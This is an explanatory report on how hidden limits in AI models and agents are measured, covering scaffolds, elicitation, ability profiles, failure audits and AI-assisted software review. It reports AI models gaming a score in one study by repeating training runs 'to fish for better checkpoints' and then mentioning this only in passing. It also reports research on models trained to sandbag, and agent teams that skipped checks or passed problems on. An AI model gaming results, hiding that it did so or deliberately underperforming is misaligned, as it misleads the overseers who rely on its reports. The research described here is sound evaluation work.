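Adding more elaborate software around a model, called a scaffold, doesn't always help. Gringras tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, well-judged refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and inside three scaffolds, and the analysis covers 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another had a second copy criticise the first copy's answer. Each of these two scaffolds lowered the overall share of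 safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, too little to matter by the standard Gringras had set in advance.

The remaining scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into smaller tasks, gives each to a separate copy of the model (a worker), and combines the results. It lowered the rate of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the splitting step tended to lose the options. In a check of 150 questions, the options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step but in at most five of the inputs to any one worker. The workers then treated the task as an open question, and the copy that combined the results had to turn their replies into a choice. This is a created bottleneck because the scaffold itself removed the options.

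To isolate the effect of format, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, measured safety was 19.6 points higher on sycophancy and 4.8 points higher on bias, while scores on a general knowledge test were 9.2 points lower. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, but another language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps reflect both the question format and the scoring method, not a change in how safe the models are.

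Averages also hid opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 do 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that people need to test each combination of model and scaffold they plan to use.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something can try many set-ups and keep the best score. This method doesn't work for sycophancy or bias. If a model gives biased answers in the set-up a hospital uses, a better score in another set-up won't help the patients.

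### Testing elicitation on hidden skills

When elicitation fails to raise a score, the model may have no further ability, or the evaluators may have used the wrong method. To judge a method, researchers need a model that they already know has a hidden skill.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues made such models by training them to do well at a task only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. If a model solves 20% of problems without the password and 60% with it, a method that reaches 50% without it has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden percentage points. Prompting often failed to recover all of the skill, but fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered it completely. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others. Results were less reliable when the researchers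 had no demonstrations and could only reward good answers.

In 2025, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made the test harder by hiding models' skills more thoroughly. Prompting could still recover the skills on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked. In a game run later that year by researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably pick them out. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too.

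This last result means that a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove the model was holding back on purpose. That matters less to someone looking for masked strengths, because an honest model that improves a lot after one example could evidently do more than the first test showed.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the skill and had correct examples of it. But evaluators of a new model may not know which skill to look for, and if the skill exceeds what people can do, they may have no correct examples to train the model on. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is safe, relies on fine-tuning as a check against deliberate underperformance. Its argument also requires that evaluators have identified all the main reasons elicitation might fall short, which it assumes without evidence.

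Elicitation also has no clear boundary, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach. Evaluators might stop after ten changes in a row have made no difference, but the eleventh could keep the harness from deleting the model's reasoning. They may also have discarded two changes that work only together, as with the two production limits in McCarl and Spreen's example. Hofstätter and colleagues found that combining methods improved elicitation.

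Evaluators can try to match the effort of likely attackers, but they have to guess what resources attackers will have and which methods they will invent. Shah and colleagues note that an attacker may put in much more effort than a developer's own testers. For this reason, Bowen and colleagues treat test results as a lower bound on the risk. A successful attempt to elicit a capability proves that the model has it, but the model may still have the capability after a failed attempt, because other methods might bring it out.

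### Finding the next weakness

A higher score after elicitation reveals a strength, but evaluators have to study the remaining failures to find the next weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol's improved score of 38.3% was still below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. OpenAI's article explains the earlier failures but not the remaining ones. Some of these may come from another fault in the harness and others from a weakness in the model, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

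Reading what a model did can reveal weaknesses even when the model succeeds. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examined 160 recorded games. Staff wrote out a correct strategy for each game, coding agents compared the models' reasoning with it, and people checked the findings.

In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter until the second level, which required the player to push objects and match shapes. The model kept a version of its old theory and never recovered. ARC Prize writes that the early success "masked a missing or distorted primitive", meaning that the model had misunderstood one of the game's basic moves. This misunderstanding was a masked bottleneck, and asking the model to explain its win could have revealed it before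 the second level.

Such explanations also need checking. In the same study, GPT-5.5 correctly noticed that one game worked like a mirror, then drifted through comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize attributed this to the model's difficulty in condensing what it saw into a theory. Two months later, OpenAI examined similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed much of it to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Losing that reasoning would probably make a player keep returning to old ideas. OpenAI's explanation may not apply to GPT-5.5, because the two studies examined different models and ARC Prize used a special mode to get GPT-5.5 to describe its thinking. Running GPT-5.5 again with its reasoning kept would test this directly.

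A better set-up can greatly raise a model's score on one task and leave its score on another unchanged. The technical report on ARC-AGI-3 gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness developed at Duke University. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% both times. In the first game, the model already had most of what it needed, and the harness removed an obstacle. In the second, it may have lacked an ability or faced an obstacle that this harness didn't remove.

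Elicitation can't supply an ability that a model lacks, although two of the usual steps, providing tools and fine-tuning, make it harder to distinguish revealing an ability from adding one. A calculator lets the whole system do arithmetic that the model may not be able to do alone. Fine-tuning on one example is unlikely to teach a complex skill from nothing, but fine-tuning on 100,000 might. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, the model built maze solvers and other tools for particular games, and the organisation describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The difference between the model's ability and the system's may not matter to people who want to know what a product can do, but it matters to anyone asking what will happen if the tools become unavailable or no longer suit the task.

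Predicting the next weakness by reasoning alone is risky, even for the people who designed the test. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI systems that learned to finish the games would next be limited by efficiency, still needing many more actions than people. But GPT-6 Astra, with the provider adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, once the best models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

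### Ability profiles

Evaluators can also look for weaknesses before they affect any larger task by testing each ability separately and listing the scores in an ability profile. This is like timing the packers on a few bags while the slow cutters are still in place, because the part being tested receives work directly.

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. Their profile covers ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points. It is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on mental tests.

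| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score doubled between the two models, but the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn new information and retain it, such as an address a user mentioned that morning or a layout they asked for last week. Hendrycks and colleagues call its absence perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI.

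A model's strengths can hide its weaknesses through workarounds that "A Definition of AGI" calls "capability contortions". The main example is relying on the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Instead of remembering a company's software from one day to the next, a model can reread all of it each morning. Similarly, a model that often misremembers facts can look them up with a search tool. In both cases the answer may be good, so the user has no reason to suspect that the model lacks an ability.

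Keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarising its old context is a workaround of the same kind. It greatly improved the model's play within a game, but it doesn't show that the model would remember the game a week later. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and won't be enough for work that builds on days or weeks of experience. Qin and colleagues' tests of personal assistants give this argument some support, since even the best real memory system did far worse than a perfect one.

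A workaround masks a bottleneck only if future tasks will require more than the workaround can deliver. Many people who use notebooks to make up for poor memories, for example, never need anything better. Evaluators can test for a masked bottleneck by making tasks longer, or by removing the workaround and measuring how much performance falls.

A profile therefore lists candidate bottlenecks but doesn't rank them, like the car factory's list of capacities without the figures for how much of each a car uses. GPT-5 scored zero on musical judgment, for example, but the profile doesn't show how much musical judgment a programming agent needs. It presumably needs none, so that zero may never limit it, while a score of 7 out of 10 in reasoning might soon do so.

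The separate scores also don't measure each ability independently. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the abilities depend on one another, and that following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. GPT-5 scored zero both on working memory for sounds and on telling speech sounds apart, so it may have failed the memory test because it misheard the material. In that case, poor hearing would be masking how well its memory works, even in a test meant to isolate memory.

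The researchers scored both models in 2025, when memory was already clearly important, so this profile also didn't predict anything about GPT-4. A profile published in 2023 and compared with the limits users met in 2025 would have been much better evidence that profiles give early warning.

Ability profiles also go out of date quickly. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to infer a hidden rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a similar ability. Newer sets of scores usually compare benchmarks rather than human abilities. *Evaluations and Measurement* gives the example of Inkling-Small, which Thinking Machines Lab released in mid-2026. It uses far less computation than the larger Inkling and comes close to it or beats it on several hard tests, but it scored 20.6% on a test of factual knowledge,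 against Inkling's 43.9%. Users might hardly notice the difference when the model has a search tool, but it would matter more on a computer with no internet connection.

### How an average can hide a zero

Combining a profile into one number can undo its main benefit. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, breaks GPT-5's working memory into four parts. As percentages of the human standard, it scored 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for images and 50 for combining different kinds of material. The ordinary average is

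(100 + 0 + 25 + 50) / 4 = 43.8.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root:

(100 × 0 × 25 × 50)^(1/4) = 0.

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 1.9 instead of zero because his method replaces a score of zero with a tiny positive number. In an ordinary average, perfect memory for text can make up for having no memory for sound. It can't in a geometric mean, or in a task that needs both.

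Fourati's general formula is the one economists use for the elasticity of substitution, with equal weights and p as the exponent. Lowering p reduces how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1 and the geometric mean at p = 0. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24%, while its ordinary average is 58%, one percentage point above the published total.

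The stricter measure, the geometric mean, is more sensitive to the weakest ability. Suppose GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage rose from 0 to 30% and its other nine scores stayed the same. The ordinary average of the ten abilities would rise by only three points, from 57% to 60%, so someone who followed only that average would think little had changed. The geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%.

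But most of that rise would come from the first small improvement, because a memory score of just 1% would already lift the geometric mean to 39%. Few tests can reliably distinguish 0% from 1%, so a single lucky answer can change the result substantially. This is one reason Fourati averages over many values of p instead of choosing a strict one.

The larger difficulty is that the value of p is an assumption about how abilities combine, and it can't be inferred from the scores. A low p is reasonable for a task that needs every ability at once, but too harsh for one that a model can do equally well by reading or by listening. Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of reasoning puzzles, where two versions of it scored about 18% and 10%. That is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ability scores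 are different quantities and could be close by coincidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that their total can mislead. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage, and so would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile, which avoids the need to choose a p.

### Abilities missing from the list

A profile can reveal weaknesses only in the abilities it includes. The theory behind this profile came from studying how people's test scores vary together. If nearly everyone had an ability equally, scores for it would barely vary, so this method would tend to miss it, however important it was. AI systems may lack some of these abilities. Sinha and colleagues found that some models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. This weakness can ruin a long task, and none of the profile's ten abilities obviously covers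 it.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their list is incomplete. It leaves out physical skills, for example, and its knowledge tests cover only some subjects. They defend it partly by saying that they set out to define human-level intelligence, not to predict which jobs AI will be able to do. A list based on people is sensible for that purpose. Evaluators with other purposes can add tests, and Fourati's formula works with any set of scores. He applied it to 17 benchmarks for four models from 2025 and again found unevenness that the ordinary average did not show. But he says that any such score depends on what the benchmarks cover, and adding tests helps only when somebody has thought of the missing ability.

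Testing models on whole tasks can help find abilities that nobody has thought of. If a model does well on every ability that a task seems to need but still fails the task, the list of abilities is probably incomplete. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and AI can't, whatever the reason. In early 2026, its games exposed a large gap between people and AI without anyone having to name the missing ability first.

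This method works best when the known weaknesses are small. If a model has no long-term memory and fails at a month-long project, evaluators will tend to blame memory. They may be right, but a second, unlisted weakness could also be contributing. To check, they could give the model perfect notes from the earlier weeks, as in a component-replacement experiment, and see whether it finishes the project.

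## Studies of AI agents and AI-assisted work after an earlier limit was lifted

When AI agents first tried to reproduce published research, many got stuck on practical steps such as installing software. By mid-2026 the best agents could usually complete those steps, so researchers could see what stopped the agents next. Another limit also appeared at software companies once AI tools made writing code faster.

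### Research agents that can do the engineering

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions whose answers were not yet on the web. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each paper's authors gave an agent their main research question, without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

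One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differ systematically from the data a model was trained on. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, a separate budget for graphics processors and full web access.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, collected outside reviews by email and produced complete papers. They got past every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers had to fix.

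The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 ("Reject") and the paper on tables scored 1 ("Strong Reject"). The graders liked the agents' opening hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas, but objected to the choice of data, the conclusions and the nearly unreadable writing. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then declared that no useful signal existed.

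The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay about the study. The researchers identified five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment about what makes research publishable | Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | When reviews found a basic flaw, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment |
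| Not backing out of dead ends | The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then never changed direction in the 100 or so hours it had left |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents spent less than half of their credit |
| Drifting from instructions | Both papers broke the length limits |

Poor judgment is hard to see in an agent that can't do the engineering. If its code keeps crashing, it never has to decide whether a result is convincing, and its paper will be worthless however good its judgment is. Most tests of research agents don't reveal poor judgment either, because the agent has to improve a fixed measure that a program can check. It doesn't have to choose the data or notice that a whole approach has failed. Drift from instructions appears only in long runs, because an agent that gives up in the first hour doesn't run for the days it might take to forget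 what it was told.

The study has some direct evidence that these weaknesses were already there. Before the main runs, the researchers tried both questions on the same model with its reasoning switched off. Those agents skimmed the literature and wrote much worse than the later ones, and also showed the same kinds of failure. Turning reasoning on improved the reading and writing, but the other failures remained. The later limits were therefore visible in the logs of the early runs, though a grade would hardly have revealed them, because a badly written paper would fail even without them.

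These early runs don't show what an agent from 2024 would have done. A component-replacement experiment could test this by having a human engineer run whatever experiments an older model proposes, and checking whether they are sensible. This would separate the model's judgment from its engineering.

The researchers asked 12 collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The collaborators anticipated the next limit, judgment, but were too pessimistic about the old one, technical errors. Ten thought the agents would take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not, and most of those who expected rejection cited a lack of creativity and judgment. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical errors also expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. The collaborators weren't certain, and their median estimate was a 30% chance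 that the agents would produce a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance.

The agents also made poor use of good advice. Each could send its paper for review to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished document. In more than a dozen reviews, this copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The model may be better at recognising poor research than at avoiding it. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. Including a few good papers by people would have shown whether the reviewer could tell good research from bad.

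To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The new agent found a real dataset with a natural shift, whereas the earlier agents had used almost entirely artificial shifts. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways. Its experiments were too small, it contributed nothing new, and its figures were misformatted.

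It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. This scaffold ran several agents at once and restarted the work whenever it stopped early, so part of the overspending may be a created problem, caused by a set-up that pushed the agent to keep going. A label such as "poor awareness of resources" can cover two faults that need opposite fixes.

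The evidence comes from two papers and five runs, including the pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the work they graded, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers disclose that several of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They also disclose that they disagree over whether the agents lacked creativity or simply got locked into their first beliefs. They say the results may not settle how much AI will speed up AI research.

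### Giving an agent the idea

An AI agent may fail at research because it has no good ideas or because it can't make a good idea work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that helps to distinguish these two causes.

Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that improves a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet connection. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

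On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar training time and counted only the changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement.

The newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did better, probably because their more recent training text included the human paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the paper's result.

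Epoch then gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still fell short of the paper's score. Of these studies of research agents, this test comes closest to replacing a single component, because the model stayed the same and only the idea was added. Fable 5 therefore already had difficulty making the idea work, but its failure to think of the idea had masked that difficulty. The results for Astra and Fable 5.1 can't establish that a later limit was already present, because the new models differed from the old ones in much more than what they knew.

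Even the test with Fable 5 doesn't show which part of the work went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could run experiments without help, so writing and launching the code may not have been the problem. Fable 5.1 gave up early, which looks more like the way their agents dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests. It would also help to know how well a skilled person does with only the paper's text, which may leave out details the inventors learned by trial and error.

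The two studies' findings on the agents' honesty differ. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In Epoch's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. The difference may be because Epoch's task gave the models a score to improve. In both studies, a person had to check all the work, and checking can become a new limit once agents produce results faster than people can read them.

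### What counts of failed runs can predict

Reading every log closely takes a long time, so researchers who want a broader picture often count the reasons for failure across many runs. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, audited 6,028 runs in which three leading models failed at hard tasks from 45 benchmarks. For each model, in both of the scaffolds used with it, the most common problems were wrong facts, faulty algorithms, and code changes that broke something the hidden tests checked.

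Two people labelled 200 of the runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the full set. Agreement was 0.66 between the two people and 0.51 between Gemini and the human labels, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was below 0.5 for six kinds of failure, so the researchers combined them under "Others". That is sensible for reporting, but a limit that is only starting to matter may well be in that group, because labellers have had little practice recognising it.

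Some of the failures came from faults in the benchmarks or the software used to run them, rather than from the agents. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest tasks as broken. One grader had a masked fault, like the rounding fault in CORE-Bench's grader. It required exact wording in log messages that the instructions never mentioned. Four tasks from another benchmark had a created fault. Their grader waited for simulated events that never happened, because the software that Shi and colleagues used to run the benchmark didn't trigger them.

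Counts of the reasons for failure are even harder to interpret when one reason dominates. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on games with hidden rules that they have to discover. In one, the agent must turn on a set of lights, but each switch may also affect other lights, and the agent has to work out how. The best of more than 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded in about 44% of the main tasks. In an audit of 47 runs, exploration failed in 38 and planning in only 2.

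If exploration stopped 38 of the 47 failed runs, at most nine got far enough to test planning properly, so the low count of planning failures doesn't show that these agents plan well. If each run has only one recorded cause, fixing exploration completely might leave planning to stop just the original 2 runs, or as many as 40 of the 47. The count is consistent with both, for the same reason that the laundry's records couldn't show how long the motors would last. Successful runs would narrow the range a little, since an agent that won must have planned well enough at least once, but the list includes only failures.

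Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, sorted AI models' failures by the stage at which they occurred. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made three attempts apiece at each of 100 real software problems. The researchers examined 243 failures by hand and compared the models' repairs with those human developers had made. The models failed most often in choosing a repair strategy and working out its logic, next most often in understanding the problem, and least often in finding the faulty code.

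Finding the fault had traditionally been one of the hardest parts of automatic repair. The change looks like a masked bottleneck being exposed, and older experiments give some support for that. Researchers often told earlier repair tools exactly where the fault was, and the tools still failed to fix many of the bugs. This component replacement showed that choosing the right repair was already a problem while fault-finding was still poor. But many of those tools worked by trying standard changes to the code, so their trouble with repairs may have had little in common with a language model's.

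A count by stage is most useful when it also gives the number of runs that reached each stage. Auditors can learn more by reading past the first mistake. Kirgis and colleagues could list five weaknesses from so few runs because their agents kept working after each error, whereas a program that crashes at its first error leaves much less to read.

### The same tasks with newer models

The best way to test whether an audit predicts the next limit would be to repeat it on the same tasks and with the same categories when a new generation of models arrives. Researchers have repeated many tests across generations, but they usually publish only a score.

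The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Clark (2026) reports in the newsletter *Import AI 464* that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, a record set by Fable 5. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects and Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%. Some limit evidently eased, but without matching counts of failures, the scores don't show whether the main obstacle of 2025 was still the main one nine months later.

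In its pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it easier to credit the speed-up to the model, because people's preferences for one model or the other can't explain it. The same design could also be used to study which limit came next, if researchers recorded what participants were waiting for or struggling with.

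*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares how AI models worked on a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. According to the post, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as cutting a training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable 5 added new ideas to a stronger starting solution. A shortage of new ideas seems to have limited the older models on this task more than the newer one. However, the task had a clear numerical goal, and agents already do best at that kind of research.

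OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, so exploration may also have become less of a limit since Xu and colleagues ran their games. If Astra does as well on OdysseyArena, few failures may be left to audit. If it doesn't, auditing its failures would show whether planning was a hidden weakness, at least on those games.

The latest models still fall short on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 25 research tasks in which agents get 12 hours to design their own experiments and choose their own measures of success. All five models tested missed the target. But a failure in November 2026 may not have the same cause as one in July. AI as Normal Technology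 reports that the team running the shadow evaluations plans to repeat them regularly. If the team keeps the same five categories, it could produce the missing series of comparable results.

### Software work once code became quick to write

Writing code is only part of a developer's job. Someone also has to decide what to build, review each proposed change, test it and release it. The effect of faster coding depends on how much time these other tasks take, and on whether extra code can make up for doing less of them. METR (2026) uses this formula for a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else:

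U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the total gain in output, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding becomes, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. METR doesn't know the elasticity for AI research, so it tries a range of values.

Suppose coding took 40% of a person's time and becomes five times as fast. If code and other work must stay in fixed proportion (σ near 0), the formula becomes Amdahl's law and output rises by a factor of 1.47. At σ = 1 the factor is 1.9, and at σ = 2 it is 2.6. In the fixed-proportion case, tasks other than coding take up 88% of the working week after the speedup. A manager could have calculated that from a time diary before buying any AI tools, so a shortage of reviewers' time is at least partly a known limit. However, the calculation assumes that each change takes as long to review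 as it did before.

The evidence on whether AI made developers faster is mixed. Kevin Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues analysed field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. In METR's early 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers working on software they knew well took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. They spent less time writing code and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output.

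METR's follow-up with later tools suggested that AI sped up developers' work, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers were by then unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI. The developers' reluctance is consistent with the tools having become more useful, but it also makes randomised trials harder to run.

Surveys also cover later stages of the work, up to delivery to users. In 2024, DORA, a research programme at Google, found that a 25% rise in AI adoption was associated with about 3% faster code reviews, but also with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% lower stability (how seldom releases cause failures or need urgent repairs). DORA suspected that AI had encouraged developers to make larger changes, which are riskier. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, 90% of whom used AI at work, higher adoption was associated with higher throughput but still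 with lower stability.

DORA's 2025 report describes AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. On this view, weak testing is a masked bottleneck, because a team can get by with poor tests when it releases two small changes a week but not when it releases ten large ones. But if the changes are also larger and less familiar to the people responsible for them, some of the trouble is new rather than previously hidden. The survey can't separate these explanations, since it relies on self-reports and compares organisations that chose how much AI to use.

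Code repositories record every change, so studies of them can show who does the extra checking. Feiyang Xu, Poonacha Medappa and colleagues studied open-source projects after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, became available. In a 2025 paper, they report that productivity rose mainly among less experienced contributors and that the new code needed more rework. The core developers, who know a project best, reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own. Core developers' time was already limited before Copilot, but the additional rework on each change was new, so this case combines a masked limit with one that the tool created.

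In 2025, Hao He, Courtney Miller and colleagues compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters added several times as much code in the first month, but the gain was gone after about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and these increases lasted. The researchers estimate that the increases helped slow later work.

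Most of that complexity is a created bottleneck, because it wasn't in the old code. The warnings are only a rough guide to defects, because many are about untidy code that works. Projects also chose when to adopt Cursor, and some may have done so at the start of a burst of work, which would make the early gain look larger and shorter-lived than it was.

Most direct figures for review time come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more changes and that review time rose by 91%. If the teams did merge almost twice as many changes, review hadn't stopped output from rising, even though each change waited longer. The increase in review time therefore doesn't show that review had become the bottleneck, though many people took it that way. Similarly,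 the largest pile in the workshop formed in front of the sewers, who weren't limiting output.

### When AI does the reviewing as well

Companies can automate a slow review step too, but this may not make it faster. In a paper presented in 2025, Umut Cihan and colleagues studied a company that added an AI reviewer to its software projects. Developers resolved 73.8% of the AI's comments, which suggests that many were useful. Yet the average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though the trend varied by project.

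The AI reviewer may have been worth using despite the longer time. Developers may have spent the extra time fixing faults that would otherwise have reached users, or dealing with trivial comments. The paper followed changes only as they passed through review, so its figures wouldn't show a later fall in failures, which could have outweighed the delay.

In March 2026, Anthropic announced a system in which a team of agents reviews each code change. It said that its engineers' code output had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. It reported that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the system. Anthropic sells the product, so these numbers need independent confirmation. If they are roughly right, human reviewers had been letting many changes through with little comment, which a weekly count of approved changes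 would not have shown. The reviewers may have lacked the time to read the changes closely.

To test whether review now limits delivery, which observation alone can't show, a company could give randomly chosen teams more reviewers, or better automatic ones, and compare how much working software each team delivers. To learn whether the limit was there before AI, it would need a similar test on teams that still write code by hand. It could hold back their finished changes for a week and then release them all to the reviewers at once, as the workshop owner could have done with her bags. This would give the reviewers a heavier load of familiar work. If they coped with that but struggled with the same number of AI-written changes, the new kind of code would be the problem.

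### Agents that leave the checking to each other

Developers can also speed up work by dividing it among several agents, which removes the limit on what one agent can do alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) examined why such teams can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored the problems they found or passed them on.

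This is a created bottleneck, because a single agent has nobody to leave the checking to. Giving that agent harder or longer tasks could reveal other weaknesses, but not this one. The tendency to leave checking to others may still have been in the model from the start, just as the packing equipment could always have jammed on loose threads. A developer could test for it before building a team by telling a single agent that a colleague will check its work and seeing whether the agent then checks less carefully.

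Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work didn't reliably help, because it gave them more chances to raise a problem without making any one of them responsible for doing so.

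## What hidden limits mean for forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI progress have to decide how much time to allow for limits that nobody has found yet. Some expect many more of them. Others think the past pace of progress already reflects such limits, so an extra allowance would count the same delays twice.

### Three views of the next limit

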